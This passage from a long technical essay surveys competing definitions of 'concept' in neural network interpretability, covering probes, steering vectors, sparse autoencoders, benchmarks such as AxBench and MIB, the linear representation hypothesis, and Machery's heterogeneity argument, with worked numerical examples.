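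Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter way to connect a content to a vehicle in 2021. The researcher first writes a small causal model of how the network might produce its output. For example, the model might output "zebra" if a thing is both striped and shaped like a horse. "Striped" is a variable in this model, and she looks for the part of the network that plays its role. To test a candidate, she runs the network on a brown horse and on a striped shirt, then copies that part's activations from the shirt run into the horse run. The network should now output "zebra". If it still outputs "horse", she has found the wrong part or the causal model is wrong.

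In causal representation learning, a "causal variable" is instead a factor in the world that helps produce the data, such as the stripes, lighting and pose that affect how a photograph of an animal looks. Joshi and colleagues explain that researchers usually aim to recover such factors only up to their order and scale, and only under certain assumptions. If two factors always change together in the data, such as a text's topic and its sentiment, no method can separate them without further information. Similarly, if all the zebras in a set of photographs are striped and nothing else is, you can't tell from the photographs whether a network has learned "striped" or "zebra".

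### Starting from the network

All of these methods require someone to think of stripes first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a program meant to find concepts that nobody had thought to ask about. ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class, such as zebras, and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail. It feeds the segments to the image classifier, groups those whose activations lie close together and discards any that fit their group badly. Each group is a concept, so one concept might be patches of zebra skin and another patches of grass.

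"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" notes that a precise definition of a concept "is not easy" and gives three requirements instead. Each example of a concept should be meaningful on its own, like a patch of stripes but unlike a single pixel. The examples should look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts. The concept should also be important for recognizing the class being explained.

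They tested the first two requirements on people. When 30 participants looked for the odd one out among six images, they were right 99 percent of the time with ACE's groups and 97 percent with groups that people had labelled. The groups were therefore coherent, but participants agreed less about what each one showed. When they described a group in one word, on average only 56 percent chose the most common word or a synonym of it. For one group of patches, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

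A concept can meet the third requirement by mattering to the network, even if it doesn't matter to the correct answer. Ghorbani and colleagues found that players' jerseys were more important than the ball for recognizing the class "basketball". Of the 50 training photographs they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. The group of jersey patches correctly describes what the network relies on, even though that is the wrong thing to rely on. In another test, they pasted pieces from a class's four most important groups at random onto a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time, so it didn't need to see the stripes on an animal shape.

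A sparse autoencoder also finds candidates without labels. Its latents are closely related to ACE's groups, since Lee and colleagues note that researchers have shown clustering and several dictionary methods to be forms of the same mathematical technique. Researchers began to use sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023, and many now call each latent a concept.

Researchers often call something a concept before they know what it is about. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, defines concepts as "interpretable computational features used by the model". But its procedure counts every dimension of the learned dictionary as a concept, and the user labels it and estimates how much it matters to the model only afterwards. Similarly, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) describes the whole approach as rebuilding activations from human-interpretable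 concepts, although the training procedure rewards accurate rebuilding from few elements and doesn't check whether people can interpret them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) identifies the same weakness in other unsupervised methods, which show users typical examples and leave them to decide what the examples have in common.

Both the dictionary and the names can therefore be wrong. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much an inaccurate dictionary can change the network's outputs. Let R be the typical error in the activations rebuilt from the dictionary, and suppose that the rest of the network can magnify a difference between activations by at most a factor L. If the network uses the rebuilt activations instead of the originals,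 its outputs will typically be off by no more than L × R. For example, with an error of 0.1 and a factor of 5, the outputs would typically be off by at most 0.5.

This guarantee applies to the dictionary as a whole and doesn't establish whether any element fits its name. A dictionary that listed the network's own neurons would rebuild the activations perfectly, even if every neuron responded to several unrelated things.

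Researchers usually check a latent's name by testing whether it predicts when the latent becomes active. The name "striped" is too narrow if the latent also responds to ladders and keyboards. But Joshi and colleagues warn that automatically written descriptions can score well on such tests even when they describe random structure. Passing also doesn't show that the latent affects the model's behaviour, or that another dictionary would contain the same latent.

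Researchers at Anthropic found a way to obtain the vehicle and its name together. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, they estimate how a small change in the layer's activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, then or later in the text. They average over many positions in 1,000 prompts, because they want a general readiness to say "striped" and not the effect of one sentence. In symbols, they calculate

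J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one, and E is the average. The matrix W turns final activations into scores for tokens, so the row of WJ for a token gives its direction.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the high-scoring tokens during the count included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. They also report that when they suppressed these representations, the model still spoke fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

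This avoids the problem of having to name a vehicle once it has been found, but it creates others. Every token has a direction, even "the", so a direction for "striped" is no evidence that the model ever thinks about stripes. The basic method also misses any content that takes more than one token to express. To test whether the "striped" direction does what its name suggests, a researcher could swap its strength with that of the "spotted" direction while the model reads about a zebra. If neither the model's reports nor its reasoning changed to match, the label would be misleading.

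Lisa Schut and colleagues had a more ambitious aim in 2023, when they looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that people could learn from the program. Joshi and colleagues cite their work as evidence that concepts from a network can improve the play of grandmasters. An unfamiliar reason for giving up a piece would fit this notion better than "striped" does, since knowing which things are striped rarely makes anyone better at a task. If grandmasters studied positions illustrating that reason and played no better afterwards, the researchers would have failed to find a concept in this sense, or at least to teach it.

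Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) borrow the phrase "unit of knowledge" from Schut's group in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, but they define the concepts they study as functions that sort situations, or parts of them, into fixed classes. They studied a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One of their concepts assigns each square the direction in which the program will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't. They could label the squares only after a game had ended, because the labels depend on the program's later moves.

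Small linear probes predicted these labels far better from the program's activations than similar probes did from the board alone, and altering the activations changed what the program did. This is good evidence that the program represents its own plans. But the test didn't require people to learn anything from these concepts, so they would count even if they were useless to a human player.

### What could a general definition require?

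Kůr and colleagues cover many of these cases by defining a concept as any function that gives each input a number between 0 and 1. They keep this function separate from its representation inside the network. For example, the network turns a photograph into an activation, and a probe extracts a representation of stripes from that activation. This representation may be a single number, a list, or a map of where the stripes are. Another function then reduces it to a score. Bottleneck models, concept activation vectors, regions and dictionary elements all fit this description, so researchers can use it to compare them and prove results about several at once.

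However, the definition excludes almost nothing. A function that gives 1 to every photograph with an even number of pixels and 0 to the rest counts as a concept. The definition also doesn't depend on how a network arrives at its scores. If one network detects alternating bands and another has memorized a list of striped animals, they have the same concept as long as they give every photograph the same score.

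Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can be identified in different instances or contexts. In their example, the word "bank" isn't a concept, because it can mean a financial institution or the side of a river and so carries different information in different sentences. "Financial institution" is a concept because it stays much the same from one sentence to the next. By this standard, "striped" should be the same information whether it describes a zebra or a shirt. They define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts when a concept is present and affects how the model expresses it. So they use "concept" for the content and "feature" for the structure that represents it, which is clearer than most usage.

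They don't say how distinct or how reusable the information has to be, though. They also use the word "feature" inconsistently. At one point they use it for any representation of a *human-interpretable* concept, so concepts that people can't interpret would have no features. Their formal definition has no such restriction.

Eleonora Poeta and colleagues require more. In a definition that Lee and colleagues quote, they say that concepts are "human-interpretable high-level features of the input data" that are important for the model's decisions. A "feature" here is a content, since it belongs to the photograph and not to the network. If a network detects stripes but ignores them when it names the animal, "striped" is not one of its concepts by this definition, although it could be one for Barez and colleagues. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) acknowledges that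 the field has several definitions and adopts only "symbolic concepts", one of the types that Poeta's group distinguishes.

Lee and colleagues also describe a tradition in symbolic AI that treats a concept as a logical predicate and characterizes it by its relations to other concepts. A head, for instance, should be part of a person or an animal, and anything striped should have at least two colours or shades. A network that called an object both striped and plain white would therefore have "striped" wrong, even if it did well on the usual test pictures. Researchers who study vision networks have so far made little use of this idea.

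### Must people be able to name a concept?

Human languages have words for things people have needed to talk about, but a network may need to keep track of other things. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim raised this problem in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, the three question whether the "languages" of machines and people fully overlap, and suggest that natural language may have no faithful description of some of what networks compute. Joshi and colleagues cite their work for the idea that people may need to invent new words for what they find.

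Something can lack a name even though people could name it. Chess players could see that one piece was attacking two others before anyone called this a fork. If a concept had to have a name, AlphaZero would gain a concept whenever a grandmaster coined a word for something it was already doing, even though the program hadn't changed. This is a good reason not to require a human name in the definition when asking what a network has learned.

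Requiring concepts to be understandable to people makes more sense when researchers want to explain a network to its users, because even a correct explanation doesn't help users if they can't recognize what it refers to. Poeta's group and Lee's group write about explanations, so this requirement is reasonable for them. But a concept can be more or less understandable, as people showed when they couldn't quite agree on a word for ACE's groups.

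Anyone who allows unnamed concepts has to explain how to tell that a network is using the same one twice. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling a magnetized iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, researchers might find that a latent with no obvious meaning has the same effect on a model wherever it becomes active. This would be evidence that the latent is a vehicle for some reusable content, even though nobody could yet say what the content was about. A sparse autoencoder can find such a latent, while a method that builds its directions from the model's vocabulary can find only what already has a word.

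The table lists the eight notions, with what researchers fix first in each case.

| "Concept" means | Formal object | How researchers get it | It is wrong if | Example | Fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled attribute | A function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1 | People label examples and the network learns to match them | The score disagrees with the labels | Concept bottleneck models | Content |
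| Direction set by examples | A list of weights with a threshold | A linear probe learns to separate two sets of examples | It fails on new examples or tracks something else they share | TCAV | Content |
| Region or curved surface | A part of activation space | A nonlinear probe or a search for curved structure | New examples fall outside it, or moving along it lacks the expected effect | Concept activation regions | Usually content |
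| Variable in a causal model | A variable matched to a part of the network | Researchers propose a model and swap activations between inputs | A swap doesn't change the output as the model predicts | Geiger and colleagues' method | Content |
| Cluster of image patches | A set of image segments | A program groups segments by their activations | People see nothing in common, or the network doesn't rely on it | ACE | Vehicle |
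| Sparse autoencoder latent | One element of a learned dictionary | A second network rebuilds activations from a few elements | Its name doesn't fit when it is active or what it does | Dictionaries in *Interpreto* | Vehicle |
| Transferable unit of knowledge | Knowledge that a person can learn from the network | Researchers look for it in the network and teach it | The learner doesn't improve | AlphaZero | Vehicle |
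| Representation the model can put into words | A direction for each token | Researchers average the effect of activations on later words | Swapping it changes neither reports nor reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Both together |

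## Do these notions pick out the same thing inside a model?

The eight notions may lead researchers to different parts of a network, in which case it matters which one a paper uses. For example, the direction that best shows whether a picture contains a dog may differ from the direction that makes a network act as if the picture contained one, even when an activation consists of only two numbers.

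### Two directions for one concept

Suppose activations average (0, 0) for pictures without dogs and (1, 0) for pictures with dogs, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so when one is higher than usual, the other usually is too. Perhaps both rise with the picture's brightness, and only the first also rises when there is a dog.

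A linear probe scores each activation with a weighted sum of its two numbers. A good probe puts the average scores of the two groups far apart compared with the spread of scores within each group. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so try (1, b). The average scores then differ by 1 whatever b is, because both groups have the same average second number. The variance of the scores within a group is

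1 + 1.6b + b²

which is smallest when b = −0.8. The best probe therefore points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the mean difference. In any number of dimensions, the best probe points along Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix that the two groups share.

The second number alone carries no information about dogs, but it shows how much of the first number is due to brightness. The probe subtracts that part, which reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 0.6. If the activations follow normal distributions and half the pictures contain dogs, the probe sorts about 80 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 69 percent for a classifier that uses the mean difference.

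However, adding the mean difference, (1, 0), turns a typical activation without a dog into a typical activation with one. Adding the probe direction, (1, −0.8), would also lower the second number, making the result unusual for either group. The mean difference is therefore better for moving an activation from one group to the other, even though the probe direction is better for telling the groups apart.

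The effect of steering also depends on later layers. If they use only the first number, a step of length 1 along the mean difference changes their input by 1, while an equal step along the probe direction changes it by 0.78. If they calculate the same score as the probe, the first step changes that score by 1 and the second by 1.28. So nobody can tell from the activations alone which direction will steer the network better.

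### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods separately on detecting concepts and on steering with them. Descriptions of 500 concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder latents, and a language model wrote training examples for each concept. The tests covered two layers in each of two small Google language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

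Their detection score is the chance that a passage containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some of the passages without the concept used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and altered its activations while it answered. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

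| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well, as we would expect from the two-direction example. When Wu and colleagues replaced each latent with the one that best detected the concept, detection improved greatly and steering got slightly worse. How well a method detected a concept was therefore a poor guide to how well it steered.

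But the direction that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks detected concepts almost as well as the probe and steered more than five times as well, so the probe's failure at steering doesn't prove that each task needs its own direction. The results for latents also depend on the quality of their descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to pick out particular words and miss more abstract themes.

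Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, trace part of the problem to how researchers choose latents, usually by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly. The paper gives each latent two scores, one for how well it responds to something in the input and one for how well it affects the output. One latent responds strongly to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Turning it up doesn't make the model write meaningfully about anything primary, and at high strength the model just repeats "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". By contrast, steering with a latent that has an output score of 0.81 produces meaningful, coherent text.

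The "primary" latent seems to register a word that the model has just read, which later layers use to predict the next word. Making the model write "primary" is a different function, so this latent doesn't look like a poor measurement of one that would do that. This is good evidence that "the latent for a concept" can refer to two different things, although a couple of examples can't show how often it does.

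Some of the other results look more like errors in choosing latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activity best correlates with a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it. It also reports that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tended to steer about equally well. A large dictionary may split one concept among several such latents, so a researcher who keeps only the top few can miss useful ones. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to *AxBench* that uses Gemma-2-9b-it and data from Stack Exchange forums, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The poor steering scores in *AxBench* may therefore depend partly on the set-up.

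Researchers could also say that a latent represents a concept only if it responds when the concept appears in the input and changing the latent changes the concept's role in the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt this test in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 to try to reproduce Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet. They could find interpretable latents and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had trouble telling latents for similar themes apart. Anthropic used a different model and much larger dictionaries, so its demonstrations may be more robust.

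### Information that the network doesn't use

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) investigated how much of the gap between reading and steering comes from how researchers fit a probe. They studied how Llama-2-7B represents people's birth years. Earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answers about birth years, so if a probe's direction had no effect, the probe was probably the problem.

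They gave the model 8,000 prompts, each containing a name followed by "was born in 19", and recorded the activation at the end of the name. To test a direction, they replaced one person's value along it with another's, such as replacing the value for someone born in the 1920s with the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its predicted birth year for the first person should move towards the 1980s.

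They compared an ordinary probe with a regularized probe, whose training penalizes large weights. They also used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until such swaps change the output as intended. In the table, always guessing the average birth year would give a reading error of 1. For the errors after a swap, the baseline is 13.7, which they got without changing the activation.

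| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after a swap | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Regularized probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The ordinary probe read the birth year best, but its direction had no useful effect on the model. Emneby and colleagues explain why by dividing activation space into perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. An ordinary probe weights each direction by its covariance with the birth year divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 2, while another has a covariance of 0.001, perhaps by chance, and a variance of 0.0001. The first gets a weight of 0.25 and the second gets 10, so the probe points mostly along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. If the penalty adds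 1 to each variance, the weights become about 0.17 and 0.001.

In the dog example, the same penalty turns the best probe from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from the mean difference. A very large penalty would align it almost exactly with the mean difference. This may help explain why the mean difference steered better than the probe in *AxBench*. However, the proof covers probes that predict a quantity, and the *AxBench* probes made yes-or-no classifications.

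An ordinary test on new people would have revealed a problem with the Llama probe. When the researchers held back a fifth of the data, the probe's error was 0.05 on the people it was fitted to and 0.38 on the others, while the regularized probe's error hardly changed. But they found that testing on new data doesn't always help when they studied a small transformer. It predicts the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states, and to predict well, it has to track how probable each state is.

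The researchers could list every sequence of up to eight symbols, so they had no sampling error. The ordinary probe recovered the probabilities almost perfectly, even from held-out sequences, but changing the activations along its directions had virtually no effect. The regularized probe steered the network well, although its reading error on the full set was about 40 times larger than the ordinary probe's.

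Much of the gap in Llama therefore came from a badly fitted probe. In the small transformer, the probe accurately read information that the network contained but didn't use, so better data would not have removed the gap. The researchers chose the penalty size that gave the best results after an intervention, so the regularized probe's agreement with the swap-trained direction is not entirely independent evidence that reading and steering converge.

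### Do dictionaries find the same units?

Sparse autoencoders would provide a standard list of concepts if every good dictionary for a network contained the same elements. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace latents in the smaller dictionary that behaved similarly. Others improved its reconstruction of activations, so the smaller dictionary must have been missing some information.

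Leask and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the larger dictionary's directions and found that its latents often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. For example, a latent for dachshunds might combine one for dogs with one for long, low shapes. Whether a network has a single concept of dachshunds would then depend on the size of the dictionary. They suggest that researchers look for other methods or choose the size that suits their task.

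Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can have different latents that occupy the same larger subspaces. For example, two dictionaries might share the part of activation space where dogs differ from one another but divide it into breeds differently. This instability counts against treating each latent as a basic unit, but the dictionaries could still describe the same underlying structure.

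*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, compares methods for finding a causal model's variables inside a network. Each method translates activations into a new set of features, and the benchmark intervenes on these features, as Geiger and colleagues do, to test whether they match the variables. Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than individual neurons. The comparison favours distributed alignment search, which is trained on the kind of intervention the benchmark uses. But the latents' poor result suggests that a dictionary designed to rebuild activations efficiently need not contain the variables a network uses for a particular task.

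Some failures may also come from looking only for straight directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear transformations did substantially better at this task in a competition based on the benchmark. But a flexible transformation could perform some of the network's computation itself, so success with one is less convincing unless it carries over to new inputs.

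### The theorem that connects the notions

The best argument that these notions coincide comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They observe that researchers mean three things when they say that a model represents a concept linearly:

- **Subspace:** the difference between "queen" and "king" points in the same direction as the difference between "woman" and "man".
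- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict the value of the concept, such as whether the next word will be male or female.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes that value without changing other concepts.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, a single inner product connects all three. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

At its last step, a language model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word it could write next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). When we compare two words, everything else cancels out:

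log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences for all such pairs point in one direction, that direction is a probe. The further λ lies along it, the more the model favours the female word of each pair. This link between subspace and measurement follows almost directly from how language models calculate probabilities.

The link to intervention is harder to establish because adding a vector to λ can affect several concepts at once. Suppose the male-to-female direction among words is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (0.8, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log odds of a female word by 1, but also those of a French word by 0.8. Adding (1, −0.8) still raises the first by 1 but leaves the second unchanged, because 1 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. The right steering vector for one concept therefore depends on which other concepts the researcher wants to leave unchanged.

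Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as sex and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They look for an inner product that makes all such concepts perpendicular. With angles measured in this way, a concept's probe direction and its steering vector become the same vector. In the original coordinates, the steering vector is

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

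where γ_W is the direction among words and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, this formula turns (1, 0) into a vector along (1, −0.8), as in the dog example. There, the correction turned a direction for moving activations into a probe for reading them. Here, it turns a probe for reading λ into a direction for moving it.

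The theorem assumes that each concept has two values, that the next word shows which one applies, and that the word pairs for a concept already share a direction. The formula also requires as many mutually separable concepts as λ has dimensions, which is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Separable concepts must be uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so knowing that a random word is French doesn't help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even then, many inner products fit, and Park and colleagues admit they have no principle for choosing the one they use.

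The result covers only the model's last step, whereas most of the experiments above altered activations in earlier layers. It also concerns an ideal probe rather than a trained one. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe could use signs of maleness to detect French, while a direction computed from word pairs would not. The theorem is therefore compatible with evidence that the probes researchers train don't steer well.

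Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, most of them grammatical, such as singular and plural. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random pairs did. A direction they calculated from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male-to-female direction did not.

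They then tested steering on prompts such as "Long live the". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The vector changed the odds of "queen" against "king" but not the odds of "King" against "king", so it didn't affect capitalization. These results support all three parts of the theory in the setting it was designed for.

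### Later tests of the theorem

The original theory needs a natural contrast, such as male and female, which many concepts lack. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) extended the theory to concepts like "animal" and tested more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3. As the extended theory predicted, a category formed a shape with flat sides, and its place in a hierarchy determined how its vector related to others.

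*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions and shapes reported in both papers occur practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. This is partly because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. Perpendicular directions for sex and language are therefore weak evidence that the model keeps these concepts separate. The objection is weaker against the steering experiments, because a vector that happened to be perpendicular to everything would not have turned "king" into "queen".

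*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds some support from robotics, where models use camera images and instructions to control a robot. It derives a link between probing and steering, confirms the link in an idealized model, and then tests a trained model, OpenVLA-OFT. Linear probing and linear steering were both competitive with much more flexible methods. Simple directions are therefore useful for both purposes, though a probe and a steering vector could each work well without being interchangeable.

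*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers another explanation for why probing and steering sometimes agree. It proposes that the linear structure reflects statistics of the answers a model might give, and that probing and steering seem to pick out a concept when those statistics match the researcher's labels. For example, a probe for "fish" that works on questions about whales and trout might be detecting which answer the model is about to give. If so, a probe and a steering vector could agree perfectly even though neither represented the concept of a fish.

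### Other attempts at unification

Fel and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that ACE and two later image methods, ICE and CRAFT, are all forms of dictionary learning. Each begins with a matrix A, which has one row of activations for each image or piece of an image, and looks for two smaller matrices such that

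A ≈ ZD

The rows of D are concept directions, and each row of Z gives the amount of each concept in one image. If an activation is roughly three times the "stripes" direction plus the "grass" direction, its row in Z contains a 3 and a 1. The next step is to estimate how much each concept matters to the network's answer. Fel and colleagues also treat this step as a single problem, that of attributing the answer to the concepts.

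*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the common form to concept bottleneck models. In these models, each concept also has a direction, and an activation can contain some or none of a concept but not a negative amount. The mixtures that a set of directions allows form a cone, so researchers can compare a cone derived from human labels with one derived from a network's activations.

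According to the same paper, the unsupervised methods differ only in their constraints, but these can greatly affect the concepts a method finds. A method that allows only one concept per image can't describe a zebra standing in grass as a mixture of stripes and grass. Machery's reply to David Danks, that a common mathematical form doesn't make things the same kind, applies here too. Researchers can use the equation to compare dictionaries, but different methods can still solve it with different dictionaries.

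*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that each type of sparse autoencoder can find only concepts arranged in the way its design assumes. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders are designed for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK autoencoders are designed for concepts that differ in angle and need equal numbers of dimensions. If "warm" and "hot" lie along the same direction, with "hot" further out, a flat boundary can separate them even though their angles are identical. So if one autoencoder finds a concept of "hot" in a network and another doesn't, the second may be unable to detect it.

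*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two standards for capturing a concept that lies on a curve, such as the angle of a stripe. If we treat dictionary elements as directions, a method has captured the curve when a fixed group of them spans the space that contains it. If we treat them as points, it has captured the curve when enough of them lie along it to reproduce its shape. The same dictionary could meet one standard and fail the other, so two studies might disagree only because they define success differently.

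*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, without referring to activation space. The objects are all those that fit every description, and the descriptions are all those that are true of every object. Suppose the only objects are a zebra, a tiger, a striped shirt and a brown horse, and the only descriptions are "striped" and "animal". "Striped" forms a concept with the zebra, the tiger and the shirt. It can't be paired with just the zebra and the tiger, because the shirt is striped too. Those two animals form a narrower concept with "striped" and "animal" together.

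Barbiero and colleagues allow for uncertainty by replacing membership with a probability, which gives the kind of concept a bottleneck model predicts. On their account, a translation is correct if the same objects fit both words, so translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" preserves the concept.

The definition connects labels, examples and predicted probabilities precisely, but it depends on which objects the researcher includes. Without the tiger and the shirt, "striped" and "zebra" would apply to exactly the same objects and so belong to one concept. The definition also covers only which objects fit which descriptions, so a direction that detects stripes and a direction that makes a network respond as if it had seen stripes could both correspond to the same concept, even if they were perpendicular.

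### Different objects or imperfect measurements?

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers begin by stating their estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. A probe measures how well someone can predict a concept from activations, while steering measures how much the output changes when someone alters those activations. These are different estimands, so a disagreement between them isn't necessarily a mistake. However, different quantities can depend on the same thing, as a ball's weight and its resistance to a push both depend on its mass.

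We can't settle the question by measuring the angle between two directions either, because the angle depends on the coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Park and colleagues show that we can stretch or skew the space of λ, and make the opposite change to the space of γ, without changing the model's predictions. In the dog example, if we transform the two numbers so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the 39-degree angle between the probe and the mean difference falls to zero, although the dogs and the network haven't changed.

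The effects of an intervention are better evidence, but they can also mislead. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate. Disabling a part may therefore have little effect even if the network had been using it, because the network has another way to do the same job.

Some of the disagreements between methods are problems of measurement. Emneby and colleagues removed much of the gap in Llama by fitting the probe differently, and some latents probably steered badly in *AxBench* because their descriptions were poor. But better measurement would not remove other differences. A latent that registers the word "primary" does a different job from one that would make the model write it, and a network does not always use the information it contains. The evidence that these notions pick out the same thing is strongest for the last step of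 a language model and for concepts that show up in the choice of the next word. Elsewhere, researchers can't assume that a direction they found with one method will work with another.

To find out which explanation is right in a given case, a researcher could fit two probes for "dog" to separate halves of the data and train two steering directions in the same way. If a probe differs from a steering direction no more than the two probes differ from each other, the difference may be noise. If the gap is larger, she can multiply the probe's weights by the covariance of the activations and then try steering with the result. In the dog example, this turns (1, −0.8) back into (1, 0). If the corrected probe steers as well as the direction trained for steering, both reflected the same structure.

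This correction probably won't close every gap. A very large penalty pushes a regularized probe towards the corrected direction. In Llama, steering got worse again when the penalty became too large, possibly because the corrected direction includes everything that tends to vary with birth year, such as the popularity of certain names.

If a gap remains, the researcher could look for a double dissociation. She would remove the part of the activations that the probe reads and test whether the network can still recognize dogs in a text and write about them. Then she would do the same with the part that steering changes. If removing the first part damaged only recognition and removing the second damaged only writing, and this held across several models and removal methods, that would be strong evidence that "the network's concept of a dog" refers to two things. If removing either part damaged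 both abilities about equally, a single underlying structure would be the better explanation.

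## Does Machery's argument carry over to neural networks?

Machery claims that people can use several bodies of knowledge about dogs for the same task, such as recognizing one. If researchers found that a network uses one part of its activations to recognize dogs in a text and another to write about them, they could fairly say that it has two representations of dogs. But they would not have shown that it can use both for the same task.

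Applied to neural networks, Machery's heterogeneity hypothesis is a claim about what a network holds. Papers' use of "concept" in at least eight senses doesn't support it, because that is a fact about researchers, who could be describing a single structure in eight ways. A network could also hold a prototype, exemplars and a theory of dogs even if every researcher used the word in the same way.

Machery wrote about human psychology, so applying his argument to trained networks is an extrapolation. Two philosophers who come close to the question leave it open. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the debate over the nature of concepts a "minefield" and asks only what it takes for part of a model to represent a concept. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations drive some of what language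 models do, but stays neutral on whether those are concepts.

### Default retrieval

On Machery's account, people keep their concepts in long-term memory. The closest thing to that in a network is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed during use. Activations are more like what a person has in mind at a given moment, since the network calculates them afresh for each input. Default retrieval would mean that the same information from the weights reaches the activations whenever the network processes the word "dog", whatever the surrounding text is about.

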